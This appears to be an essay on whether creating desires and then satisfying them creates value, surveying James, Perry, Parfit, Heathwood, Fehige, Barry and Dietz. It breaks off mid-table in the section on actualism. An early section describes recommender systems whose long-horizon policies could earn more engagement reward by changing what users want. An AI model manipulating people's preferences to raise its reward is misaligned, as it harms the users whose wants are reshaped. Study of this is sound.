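# Creating desires in order to satisfy them: the objection to desire theories of value, and the incentive of AI systems to change what people want

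## Value as whatever someone wants

Creating desires in order to satisfy them is a test case for any theory that bases value on wanting. If things have value because someone wants them, then a person who creates a want in someone else and satisfies it seems to have created value, and many philosophers find that absurd. The question also arises in practice with software that chooses what people see and learns from their clicks and viewing time. Such software can sometimes score better by changing what its users want than by giving them what they already wanted. Both debates rest on the idea that what is good depends on what people want, which two Harvard philosophers, William James and Ralph Barton Perry, stated in an unusually simple form.

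### Good as the satisfaction of demand

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagines a universe with physical and chemical facts but no minds. Nothing there could make one state of affairs better than another. Once the universe contains a single sentient being, things become good as soon as that being feels them to be good. James thinks the only possible reason to leave any creature's demand unsatisfied, however slight the demand or weak the creature, is that another creature demands the opposite. He considers tests of goodness that earlier moralists had proposed, including happiness, the will of God and the survival of the species, and finds each too narrow or too vague to cover every case. He concludes that "the essence of good is simply to satisfy demand."

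This argument applies to demands regardless of where they come from. James treats the historical origin of our moral ideas as a separate, psychological question and holds that a desire makes itself valid "by the fact that it exists at all."

For James, the best imaginable world would satisfy every demand as soon as someone made it. In the real world demands conflict, since a man cannot spend his money and also grow rich. James's practical rule is therefore "to satisfy at all times as many demands as we can," and when ideals conflict he hopes that the more inclusive side wins, the one that does some justice even to the losers. He also states the rule as causing the least total dissatisfaction. The two versions are much the same as long as the set of demands is fixed. They differ when someone can create new demands, because creating a demand and promptly meeting it raises the number of satisfied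 demands without changing the amount of dissatisfaction. James does not discuss that case.

### Perry's definition

In *The Definition of Value* (1914), Perry argued that value consists in the fulfillment of interest. He developed the idea into a system in *General Theory of Value* (1926) and again in *Realms of Value* (1954). The opening chapter of *Realms of Value*, *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, has the best-known wording, that a thing has value "when it is the object of an interest — any interest." Peace, for example, is valuable because people take an interest in it.

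Perry uses the word "interest" broadly, for liking, desiring, willing, loving and hoping, and also for their opposites, such as hatred and fear, which give their objects negative value. All of these attitudes are for or against something. Attention alone is not an interest, since a person can turn toward a sudden noise without caring about it either way. Interests need not be selfish, so a nurse's concern for her patient's recovery is as much an interest as her concern for her wages. Perry's test is whether expectation guides action. People have an interest in peace when they act because they expect their actions to bring it about or prevent it. Desire, in the sense of wanting something to be so, is only one kind of interest. In 1914 Perry also listed interests as "original or acquired," and did not suggest that the acquired ones confer less value.

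On this view, value is a relation between a thing and somebody's attitude. Perry compares it to being a brother, which nobody could discover by examining one man in isolation. The same object can be both good and bad without contradiction, once we specify whose interests are meant. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore had objected that if "good" only reports the speaker's own interest, two people who argue about what is good are talking about different things. Perry agreed, and avoided the problem by counting anyone's interest, not just the speaker's. So a statistician who feels neither hunger nor pity can judge correctly that bread is good for a starving man.

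Perry supports his claim that value is not a quality in the thing itself by appealing to what we notice when we pay attention. If you try to locate the blue of the sky in yourself, you fail, but if you try the same with the tiresomeness of a place, you find that it is your own fatigue. This is suggestive at best, because a defender of objective value could reply that goodness is more like the blue. But Perry did not rely only on this evidence. He conceded that ordinary speakers mean many things by "good," and he offered his definition as a proposal, to be judged by its clarity and by how well it describes human life. A clash with common opinion therefore counts against the definition but is not enough to refute it.

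In his 1914 paper, an object has value insofar as it fulfills an interest, but in his 1954 book, *Realms of Value*, it only has to be the object of an interest. The book's third chapter, *The Object of Interest*, explains that hunger is an interest in food, not in appeasing hunger, and that a house draws value from the builder's interest only while it is still a project. Once the house is built, it needs another interest to give it value, such as the owner's enjoyment of living there. On the later wording, producing a want gives its object value even before anyone fulfills the want.

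Perry considers the obvious problem of drug addiction and accepts that an addict's craving makes the drug good. But other interests, such as an interest in health, can oppose the craving and so give the craving itself a negative value, which may outweigh the value it gives the drug. Perry thus lets every desire confer value and sorts desires afterwards. Other philosophers wanted to sort them first, as John Dewey did when he distinguished the desired from the desirable.

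### How one value ranks above another

Perry devotes the fourth chapter of *Realms of Value*, "Gradation, Integration, and Mutation," to the sorting. He recognizes seven standards, which differ in scope.

Preference and intensity apply within a single interest. Preference is the ranking of its objects: one person's taste in painting may put Titian above Picasso. Intensity is how high the interest rises at a given time, so food is worth more to a ravenous person than to the same person after dinner. Strength, for Perry, is the precedence an interest takes over a person's other interests in the use of their limited energy. An appetite for drink is stronger in a man whose life it takes over than in a man who can leave it alone.

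We can compare different people's interests by their duration, number and enlightenment. A lasting love gives its object more value than a passing fancy does. There is more suffering when a whole city is bombed than when one person is hurt, because more people suffer, even if none of them suffers more than that one person. Enlightenment concerns the beliefs behind an interest. If a government pursues a policy because it falsely expects to gain territory, its interest in the policy can be criticized for resting on that false belief.

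Perry saw no way to combine these six into one score. Any rule for how much intensity equals a year of duration, for example, would be arbitrary or would bring in some further interest from outside.

Inclusiveness, the seventh standard, avoids the problem. If one set of interests contains all of another and more, it is greater however one weighs intensity, duration and number. Perry uses this standard to place a person's whole will above any one appetite, and the interest of a society above that of one of its classes. He had made the same point in 1914, when he argued that an organized life is better than a string of indulged impulses because the fulfillment of interest is good, "and therefore the more the better." The later argument about created desires depends on this standard. A life that keeps all its fulfilled interests and gains one more ranks above the same life without it, wherever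 the new interest came from.

By Perry's standard of inclusiveness, adding a new interest makes a collection of interests better only if the old ones survive intact. If the new interest pushes out an old one, neither collection contains the other, so the standard doesn't rank them. Perry's own psychology suggests that this will happen often, because he thought interests draw on something like a limited fund, so that as one grows the others tend to weaken.

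Perry also knew that interests can be created, and the same chapter ends with a survey of how they arise. Hatred of one man spreads to his innocent family. Means turn into ends, as with a chimpanzee that learned to exchange poker chips for food at a vending machine, then worked for the chips and hoarded them when the machine was not available. Enthusiasm and panic pass from person to person, sometimes by design, as when a persuasive speaker displays the attitude he wants to implant in his listeners. Perry sets no special rule for interests incited on purpose. He says that whether any change of interest is for the better depends on the standards of rank alone. A public servant whose ambition drives out the wish to serve has changed for the worse morally, while a man who took up a craft to get ahead and came to love the work has changed for the better. Most of Perry's examples concern a motive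 that changes or gives way to another. He does not discuss an interest added purely so that someone can fulfill it.

In his writing on morality elsewhere, he is less enthusiastic about sheer quantity than the slogan of 1914 suggests. In *The Interpretation of Moral Concepts*, the seventh chapter, he distinguishes good in the general sense, which any positive interest confers, from moral good, which requires that interests harmonize. When people say that progress does not make anyone happier, he takes them to mean that it brings new interests, which then have to be reconciled with the old.

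### Value, well-being and the measurement of welfare

Perry's definition is a theory of what it is for anything at all to have value. Writers often conflate it with two similar claims.

One theory that bases value on what people want is the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, which concerns what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) describes its simplest form, in which getting what one wants is good in itself for a person and failing to get it is bad, and both matter more the stronger the desire. A desire is satisfied when the wanted state of affairs occurs, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. There are two ways to assess a whole life. One is to add up the satisfactions and frustrations within it, and the other is to ask which life, taken as a whole, the person most wants to lead. These can disagree, since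 someone may prefer a life with fewer satisfactions.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Heathwood discusses, shows how this theory differs from Perry's. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. On Perry's definition the recovery has value, which hardly anyone would dispute. On the simplest desire-satisfaction theory the recovery also makes Parfit's own life go better, which Parfit found implausible. A reader can accept the first result and reject the second, or do the reverse. Thomas Hobbes, for example, called good whatever a man desires, but he seems to have denied that anything is good except in relation to some person.

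The other claim comes from economics. Arthur Pigou, one of the founders of welfare economics, held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Since nobody can measure those directly, he proposed using money to measure people's desires and aversions, which he treated as evidence of their welfare. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

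Suppose an advertisement doubles what a man will pay for a watch. An economist who follows Pigou can say that what he will pay has become an unreliable measure of his welfare, because he may enjoy the watch no more than before. This reply isn't available to someone who equates welfare with satisfied preference, at least in the simplest version of that view, because there is no fact about the man's welfare beyond his preferences for the measure to get wrong.

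### Recommender systems

Recommender systems use data on clicks where economists use data on purchases. A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a user, usually to raise clicks, viewing time or another measure of engagement. In a video feed, each time the user finishes or skips a video, the system picks another based on what it has observed so far, using a rule called its policy. Each pick receives a numerical reward, such as the minutes the user spent watching, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count toward that total. A myopic system counts only the next step, so it shows whichever video the user will probably watch longest right now. With a horizon of two hundred videos, the best policy might begin with a chess clip that the user abandons after ten seconds, if a few such clips tend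 to lead to whole evenings of watching chess.

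## The argument that creating and satisfying desires creates value

A video feed that turned someone into a keen viewer of chess and then supplied the chess would have produced both a want and its fulfillment. Philosophers who ask whether this is worth anything usually write about pills, drugs and hypnotists instead of software, but the argument is the same:

1. What someone wants has value because someone wants it.
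2. More fulfilled wants, or stronger ones, make more value.
3. It is possible to produce both a want and its fulfillment.
4. So producing a want and its fulfillment produces value.

James and Perry both held the first premise, but it has always had opponents. The essay collection *Preferences* has an epigraph from each side, one from James and one from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that the strength of a desire doesn't justify satisfying it, just as the strength of a conviction doesn't prove it true.

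James's rule of satisfying as many demands as possible and Perry's standard of inclusiveness are both versions of the second premise. The simplest desire-satisfaction theory expresses this premise arithmetically.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that one can make a desire and the world match by changing either one. A friend who gets you interested in opera and then buys you a ticket changes both.

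### The thing wanted and the getting of it

The first premise is about what is good once somebody wants something, and it leaves open whether it is good that they want it. Promises are similar. A neighbor who has promised to water your plants ought to water them, but it doesn't follow that she should make easy promises to other people just so that she can keep them.

The conclusion depends on what is good when a person gets what they want. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) discuss two answers in *Value Based on Preferences*. On the satisfaction reading, the good thing is the fact that a preference is satisfied, which includes both the wanting and the getting. On the object reading, the good thing is the state of affairs that the person wants. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) explain in a commentary that much of the paper is a dialogue in which Österberg defends the satisfaction reading and Rabinowicz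 defends the object reading.

Each reading fits a different picture of an ideal judge, and van Roojen (1996) describes both pictures in another commentary. A benevolent spectator looks on from outside and wants everybody's wishes to come true, so he could get more of what he wants by giving people extra wishes that are sure to come true. A participant takes on other people's wishes as her own. If she takes on a hungry man's wish for bread, she wants bread, and giving people extra wishes would not help her get it.

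The argument therefore depends on the satisfaction reading, on which the good thing is the combination of wanting something and getting it. On this reading, anyone who creates a desire and satisfies it creates one more good thing. If the good thing were instead the object desired, such as bread, making someone hungry would not create any more of it.

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that the satisfaction reading gives up what made desire theories attractive. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. The meeting appeals to her, but she may be indifferent to the more complicated fact that she wants to meet him and does. On the satisfaction reading, that fact is what benefits her, whether or not she cares about it. Desire satisfaction then looks like an objective good, one that benefits people whatever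 their attitude to it. Adding a desire that her desires be satisfied doesn't help much. Either satisfying that desire is good for her regardless of what she wants, or yet another desire is needed to make it good, and so on without end.

*Inducing Desire Satisfactions* (2008), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, attributes the natural appeal of the satisfaction reading to an ambiguity in the claim that everyone wants to get what they want. The claim may mean that a person wants each of the particular things she now wants, which is trivially true. Or it may mean that she wants to have satisfied desires, whatever those desires turn out to be. On the second meaning, one could do her a favor by giving her a strong desire to count blades of grass and then letting her count them.

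A reader of the post objected that people sometimes do want future desires satisfied, whatever those turn out to be. Parents want this for their children, and people planning for retirement want it for their older selves. The reply was that such hopes have limits, because we trust that later desires will develop sensibly from present concerns. No parent would let a mad scientist turn a child into someone content to count blades of grass. That seems right about parents, but it shows only what they want for their children. A defender of the argument can say that parents are mistaken about what would benefit their children.

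### A pill that always pays

Suppose Ana has three satisfied desires, with strengths 5, 4 and 3, and one frustrated desire of strength 2. On the simplest desire theory, her life scores 12 − 2 = 10. A pill then gives her a new desire, of strength 6, that the Moon keep circling the Earth, and leaves her other desires unchanged. The Moon keeps circling for the rest of her life, so her score rises to 16. A desire of strength 60 would have raised it to 70, and the score has no obvious upper limit.

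The result depends on whose desires do the scoring. There are three possibilities:

| Desires used for scoring | Life without the pill | Life with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Those Ana has in each life | 10 | 16 |
| Those she has without the pill | 10 | 10 |
| Those she has with the pill | 16 | 16 |

The pill improves Ana's life only in the first row, where we judge each life by the desires she has in it. If we judge both lives by the same set of desires, they get the same score whichever set we pick, because the Moon keeps its orbit in both.

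The table also shows that the object reading alone doesn't block the argument. Someone can hold that the good thing is the Moon's orbit, add that it is good for Ana only in the life where she wants it, and get 10 and 16 again. Van Weelden grants that the two readings may agree completely about how well off anyone is. Rabinowicz's version blocks the argument because it also holds desires fixed. As van Roojen explains, it uses people's actual preferences to judge even imaginary situations in which they would have different ones.

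Van Roojen observes that holding desires fixed can favor giving people in an imagined situation things that nobody there wants. Parfit had a more everyday objection, which Heathwood (2020) reconstructs in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. You stay home to read *King Lear* and are glad all evening that you did. If you had gone to a party instead, you would have been just as glad of that. Judged by your actual preferences, the evening at home was better. But if you had gone out, the party would have been better by the same method, so each evening turns out better than the other. Parfit concluded that we should judge each alternative by the preferences the person would have in it. This view is the first row of the table and the main reason the argument is hard to dismiss.

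### Parfit's addict

Parfit did not accept everything that follows from the first row. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if it went unmet for an hour, but Parfit will give you ample supplies, so this will never happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

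A theory that adds up desires implies that someone who addicts you to a drug and then keeps you supplied has done you a great favor. You would probably wish to be free of the drug, but that wish needn't change the result. If you have one craving a day, and fulfilling it counts for 5 while the frustrated wish to be free counts for −3, your life still gains 2 points every day.

Parfit thought this absurd and proposed that desire theories count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, if you became one, would prefer to stop. Your morning cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account in forming those preferences.

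Heathwood doubts both the remedy and Parfit's example. A single morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it is unclear why the desire for it isn't global. The example may also be impossible. In it, you want the injection intensely, know you are getting it, and still want it as you get it, yet you feel no pleasure. But on Parfit's own theory, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it, so the injections would have to be pleasant.

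Heathwood argues that once we add the pleasure, little is left to object to. By a standard textbook definition, addiction involves serious distress or harm, and Parfit has ruled these out. Our objection may come mostly from the word "addict". Without the distress or harm, the case resembles acquiring a taste for morning coffee that you can always get. You still wish you didn't have the craving, but Heathwood compares this to the discomfort of someone with a severe religious upbringing who disapproves of innocent pleasures. It would be best for that person to lose the disapproval, and second best to enjoy the pleasures anyway.

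Heathwood's earlier paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), explains the case differently and allows for a joyless addict. We use "desire" both for whatever disposes a person to act and for being genuinely attracted to something. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off but gets nothing out of doing so. Heathwood's theory counts only desires in the second sense, so if Parfit's addict is like this man, he gains nothing from his injections. If the drug does attract him, he benefits, much as he would from a new hobby.

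This is a good reply to the case as Parfit tells it, but anyone who gives it must still accept the argument's conclusion for every desire that involves real attraction. Parfit's remedy has a similar limit, because it depends on the addict still wishing to be free. A drug that also gave him a global preference for the drugged life would satisfy both kinds of desire, and a global theory based on the preferences he then had would not count the drugged life as worse for him.

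Parfit also used global preferences to argue against the second premise, that more fulfillment creates more value. He compared fifty years of extremely high quality with an indefinitely long life in which each day contains a few small pleasures. If we judge a life by adding up its fulfilled desires, a long enough drab life is better. Parfit did not believe that the drab life would be better, and he expected that he would globally prefer the fifty years.

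Heathwood accepts that the drab life is better and defends this in small steps. A hundred years at 95 percent of the original quality seems better than fifty years at full quality. Two hundred years at 95 percent of that reduced quality seems better again. After about ninety such steps, the life is immensely long, but each year is worth roughly a hundredth of what it was at the start. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to find a step where doubling the length isn't worth a 5 percent loss of quality, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Appealing to global preferences doesn't easily avoid the conclusion, since most people would prefer the longer life at each step.

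### The red tree

Christoph Fehige describes a case with no craving and no threat of withdrawal. We paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favor.

Most people will say no, and Heathwood's points about the word "addiction" don't apply here. But they might say no because Kate's desire is remote from her own life, rather than because it was implanted. For all we know, she lives in Norway and will never see the tree. Her desire would then be as remote from her life as Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery, a desire that nobody implanted.

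A fairer test would compare Kate with a woman who has wanted that tree to be red since childhood, without taking any pill. If painting it does little for her either, the example shows only that some desires are about things too distant from our lives to affect our well-being. If painting it benefits her but not Kate, the pill makes the difference. We could run the same test on Ana and the Moon. In both cases, I think it is less obvious that the pill is the whole problem than the usual telling suggests.

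### Rawls's charge and Barry's answer

If a life is better the more satisfaction it contains, it can be worth replacing an old desire with one that is easier to satisfy, as well as adding new desires. In 1982 Rawls objected that utilitarians who think of the good in this way treat people as "bare persons." Such people have no settled idea of how to live. They will change their desires and character, and drop any attachment or loyalty, if doing so promises more satisfaction overall.

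The political theorist Brian Barry replied to Rawls's objection in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989). He agreed that the objection would succeed if the theory held that it is good to have as many satisfied desires as possible. But he thought it more plausible that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have. He favored "making desires satisfied" and was neutral about "making satisfied desires." He credited the wording to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, and it imitates a slogan about population, that we should make people happy but have no duty to make happy people.

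Barry illustrates the point with a film, *Oh, God! You Devil*, in which an unsuccessful songwriter sells his soul for success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while somebody else lives his old life, in his house and with his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry thinks he is right, because the songwriter wanted to keep his own life and have his own songs become hits.

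Heathwood tests the same point with another case and reaches the opposite conclusion. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. If you accept, you can never go back. A pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life, and in the end you will have far more satisfied desires than if you had stayed. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for him but says he would turn it down. He doesn't consider this irrational, because he agrees with Parfit that a rational person need not always aim at what is best for himself. This weakens Rawls's charge, since the theory no longer implies that anyone should take the pill. But Heathwood leaves open what makes the refusal rational, which is the question Rawls cared about.

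The case is harder when the person doesn't choose the change. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace his love of his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking with tastes that are easier to satisfy. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, asks what we should think about forcing the pill on him. On a theory that adds up satisfaction, the pill would be better for him if it raised his lifetime satisfaction, however much he hates the idea. One can still oppose forcing him, perhaps because it would violate his consent or undermine trust. But St. Jules thinks these replies wrongly treat the pill as a benefit that we have reasons to withhold, when by his own standards it is a harm. Arneson himself took the milder view that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the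 friend's sake.

*The Desire Machine* explains why it is hard to find a rule that condemns such pills without also condemning ordinary growth. If we judge a change of desire by the desires a person had beforehand, nearly every change looks like a mistake, including a child's loss of the ambition to be an astronaut. If we judge it by the desires the person has afterwards, desires that are easy to satisfy look better, and those already satisfied look best. The extreme case is a machine that operates on your brain so that you want whatever actually happens, which would end your frustration but also remove any reason to do anything.

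One could rule out the machine by requiring new desires to be a coherent extension of the old ones. But an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, and we don't think growing up was irrational. *The Desire Machine* instead proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more the more its object deserves to be wanted. People leaving the machine would want every injustice in the world to continue, and getting that would do them little good. This gives the right answer about the machine, but it requires giving up the first premise, because how much value a thing has for someone would no longer depend only on whether, and how much, they want it.

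### Reasons for each view

Barry divides desire-satisfaction theories into two kinds. On the proactive view, gaining a new satisfied desire benefits a person. On the reactive view, a person benefits only when desires they already have are satisfied. The argument from created desires is sound only if something like the proactive view is true.

Everyday examples support the proactive view. As Heathwood notes, we benefit people when we introduce them to a food or hobby that they come to love. Someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing out, even if none of their few desires is frustrated. These examples are persuasive, but they don't isolate the value of creating and satisfying a desire. A new hobby also brings pleasure, so a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, would recommend it too. It may also satisfy an older desire to have something to do.

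Another argument appeals to symmetry. It seems bad for a person to acquire a strong desire that can never be satisfied. If a new frustrated desire makes a life worse, it would be odd if a new satisfied desire made it no better. A defender of the reactive view can accept this asymmetry, but then needs to explain it. Fehige accepts it in his antifrustrationism, the view that frustration is bad but satisfaction is never good in itself.

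I think the best support for the proactive view comes from the badness of death. Death seems bad even for people who have no desires about the coming decades, such as a newborn baby, a carefree teenager who has never thought about them, or someone too heartbroken to care. On the proactive view, death deprives them of the satisfied desires they would have had later. The reactive view doesn't count those desires, so it is hard to explain what a long and happy life would have given the baby.

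The argument for the reactive view starts with the cases already described. It is hard to believe that we help people by giving them a daily craving for a drug or a wish about a distant tree. Some of these examples may have flaws, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

It also fits what desires are for. We try to change the world to fit our desires, whereas our beliefs are supposed to fit the world as it is. A man who wrongly believes that his fence is green, and paints it green to make his belief true, has missed the point of having beliefs. Someone who learns to want whatever she is sure to get seems to be cheating in a similar way. But people sometimes have good reason to give up a hopeless desire, and we don't think they are cheating when they do.

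The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person must suit that person. Hypnosis or brain surgery might make someone care about things she would never otherwise have cared about. Those things would then match her desires, but only because somebody had altered her to match them. Many people are drawn to desire theories because they don't want a person's good to be alien to her or imposed against her judgment, and a good created this way looks like both.

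This connects with Van Weelden's worry about objectivity. On the proactive view, satisfied desires are good for people to acquire, even people who don't care about acquiring them. On the reactive view, there is nothing that everyone needs more of. The reactive view also fits David Hume's view that reason serves our passions and cannot tell us which ones to have. On Hume's view, deliberation helps people get what they already want, and the ease of satisfying a new desire is no reason to adopt it.

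These points show that the reactive view captures why people find desire theories attractive, while the proactive view better explains why it is good to go on living. Neither list of points decides between the two views, because a theory that accounts for one list tends to account poorly for the other.

### Replacing a desire with one just as strong

The proactive view gives existing desires no priority over new ones, even when creating a new desire would not increase total satisfaction. Yu, in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality, where "prudential" means concerned with one's own good. The philosopher Dale Dorsey devised the standard example. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut, and she has only one set of tests left. She could take the tests, which in Yu's version she would pass, or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an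 equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. Either way, she ends up with one satisfied desire of the same strength. The theory therefore implies that she should be indifferent as far as her own good is concerned, which almost nobody believes.

Dorsey proposes that reasons of self-interest come only from what a person wants independently of the choice she is making, so Faith has no such reason to take the pill. Yu objects that people sometimes do have reason to change their desires. A man who badly wants to be taller but can't be would be better off if he came to like his height.

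Yu's own solution is to keep the theory as it is and point out that Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out. People want to keep the desires that make them who they are, as a lifelong fan of the Boston Red Sox wants to go on caring whether the team wins. They dislike having their minds changed artificially. They also want meaningful lives, and it is more meaningful to work for years toward a goal and reach it than to drop it at the last minute. When we read about Faith, we assume that she is like us in these ways.

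Any one of these hidden desires breaks the tie. Suppose her ambition has a strength of 5 and she has one hidden desire, to keep that ambition, with a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, both are satisfied and she scores 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, her desire to be a pilot is satisfied but her hidden desire is frustrated, so she scores 5 − 3 = 2.

Suppose the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to lose her old ambition. Taking the pill then scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, still less than the 8 for refusing it, because the hidden desire counts twice, once as a gain if she refuses and once as a loss if she takes it. A new desire has to be twice as strong as the hidden one to cancel it. With a new desire of strength 6, both options score 8, and Faith should again be indifferent. Yu accepts this, and suggests that self-respect might still give her reason to become an astronaut, even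 if her own good does not.

Above that strength, taking the pill scores higher than refusing it. With a new desire of strength 9, taking it scores 11. More generally, St. Jules points out that one can stipulate that the gains from the pill exceed every loss, including the frustration of hidden desires and global preferences. Likewise, if Ana has a hidden desire of strength 3 not to have her mind altered, she scores 13 with or without the Moon pill, and a pill that gave her a slightly stronger desire would be good for her. Yu's reply explains why most people are right to refuse most pills, but it doesn't show that created desires add no value.

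Yu would not regard that as a failure, and compares Faith to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream. The child can have chocolate, or she can swap her desire for an equally strong desire for vanilla and have vanilla. She has no deeper feelings about either flavor, and it seems clear that neither option is better for her. Yu concludes that if Faith really had no hidden desires, her case would be exactly the same. Someone who holds the reactive view can answer that we are indifferent between the child's options only because so little is at stake, and that an ambition held for many years gives Faith a reason to keep it even if she has no further desire to do so.

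## Theories on which created desires add no value

On the reactive view, people benefit only when they get what they already want, so Ana gains nothing from a pill that makes her want the Moon to keep circling the Earth. Anyone who holds this view needs a general theory of well-being with that result, which is harder to state than the verdict about Ana. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, examines the candidate theories and finds serious problems with all of them.

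### Nora and the book

Suppose a hypnotist makes Nora want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic, and then gives her one. She had never wanted the book before, and owning it serves none of her other desires. Dietz uses a case like this to set two tests for any theory.

The post-acquisition test concerns Nora after the hypnosis. Now that she wants the book, getting it should make her better off, however the desire arose. She has a self-interested reason to buy a copy, and her friends have a reason, out of kindness, to buy her one.

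In the bystander test, Nora's brother learns what the hypnotist is going to do but cannot stop it. He orders the book in advance so that it will arrive once she wants it. He seems to be helping her, even though she does not want the book when he orders it.

Dietz thinks people drawn to the reactive view should accept both tests. After the hypnosis, Nora wants the book. From her brother's position, it is already settled that she will want it. But anyone who holds the reactive view must also accept a third verdict, that the hypnotist does Nora no good by giving her the desire, even if he is certain to supply the book.

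The simplest desire theory passes both tests but gets the third verdict wrong. If a satisfied desire counts for 1 and a frustrated one for −1, Nora scores 1 with the desire and the book, −1 with the desire alone, and 0 with neither. The theory therefore implies that the book benefits her once she has the desire, but also that hypnotizing her and then giving her the book makes her better off than leaving her alone.

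Let *s* be Nora's score if she wants the book and gets it, *f* her score if she wants it and doesn't get it, and *n* her score if she never wants it. Both tests require *s* > *f*, and the third verdict requires that *s* be no greater than *n*. So *n* must be greater than *f*, and creating the desire can make her worse off but never better off. Someone who finds this too bleak as a general account of desire can either treat created desires as a special case or let a life's score depend on something besides what happens in it, such as which life is the actual one, what the date is, or who is judging.

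### Satisfaction as the repayment of a debt

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige, who devised the case of Kate and the red tree, assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, so creating a desire and satisfying it adds no value in itself. On this view, called antifrustrationism, frustration is bad for a person and satisfaction only prevents or removes it.

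The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to a ledger. Creating a desire enters a debit, and satisfying the desire cancels it. If Nora's new desire has a strength of 5, her account runs as follows:

| Event | Entry | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Nora has no desire for the book | none | 0 |
| The hypnotist makes her want it | −5 | −5 |
| The book arrives | +5 | 0 |

The book is worth 5 to her no matter who sends it, so antifrustrationism passes both of Dietz's tests. The episode as a whole is worth nothing, as the reactive view requires. Parfit's addict also gains nothing overall, since each morning's injection only satisfies that morning's craving.

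Before taking the Moon pill, Ana scores 10 on the simplest theory but −2 on antifrustrationism, which counts only her frustrated desire. The pill leaves the −2 unchanged, as it should. But someone who never exists has no frustrated desires and scores 0, so antifrustrationism implies that Ana's life is worse for her than never having been born. Even if she got everything she wanted, her life would only score 0. Fehige accepts this. Dietz expects most people to balk at it, and points out that nothing in the original case for the reactive view was pessimistic. People can dislike the idea of a hypnotist adjusting their desires to fit the world without thinking that life is never better than not existing.

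A defender could apply the ledger only to implanted desires and count the satisfaction of all other desires as a gain. Nora's balance would still end at 0, and Ana would get her 10 points back. This version needs a principled way to tell the two kinds of desire apart. It also implies that people gain by acquiring and satisfying as many desires that were not implanted as they can, which the reactive view denies.

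Dietz also objects that antifrustrationism does not suit people who favor the reactive view because they reject objective goods and evils. It removes an objective good, satisfaction, but keeps an objective evil, frustration. It resembles a version of hedonism on which pain is bad and pleasure is worth nothing. This is not a problem for someone who wanted a reactive theory only because of the examples of the addict and the red tree.

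A more practical difficulty is that antifrustrationism rules out gains from creating desires but not from deleting them. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes a two-step version of the machine that makes people want whatever happens. It first deletes a person's unsatisfied preferences and then creates the strongest possible preferences for everything to be as it is, even trivial facts such as the day of the week on which the last dinosaur died. If Fehige is right, the second step adds no value, but the first does people as much good as giving them everything they wanted. Ana's score, for example, rises from −2 to 0 whether she gets what she wants or stops wanting it.

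Removing a desire is sometimes kind. The same paper describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sports instead. But they would do this only because she cannot have what she wants, and antifrustrationism gives them no reason to try singing lessons first.

Antifrustrationism at least explains why a new hopeless desire would be bad for someone when a new satisfied one isn't good, which is hard to explain on other reactive theories. Dietz notes a similar puzzle about having children. Many people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. He suggests that recent attempts to explain that asymmetry might offer defenders of the reactive view a better model than the ones he considers, but he does not develop such a model.

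### Counting only actual desires

Barry's own statement of the reactive idea was that it is good for people to get what they actually want. *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991) supports this starting point by arguing that maximizing the satisfaction of wants as such treats wants as having moral claims of their own, apart from the particular people who have them, when what matters is how those people's lives go. This is a fair complaint about slogans that call for maximizing satisfaction, but it does not settle Nora's case, because she is a particular person and the desire is hers once the hypnotist has finished.

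Actualism makes the idea precise. It measures Nora's well-being in any possible situation by how well that situation satisfies the desires she has in the actual world, including desires she will actually have later. Her scores therefore depend on what the hypnotist in fact does:

| Situation | Score if he actually hypnotizes her | Score if he actually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis and the book | 1 | 0 |
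| The book without hypnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Hypnosis without the book | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 |

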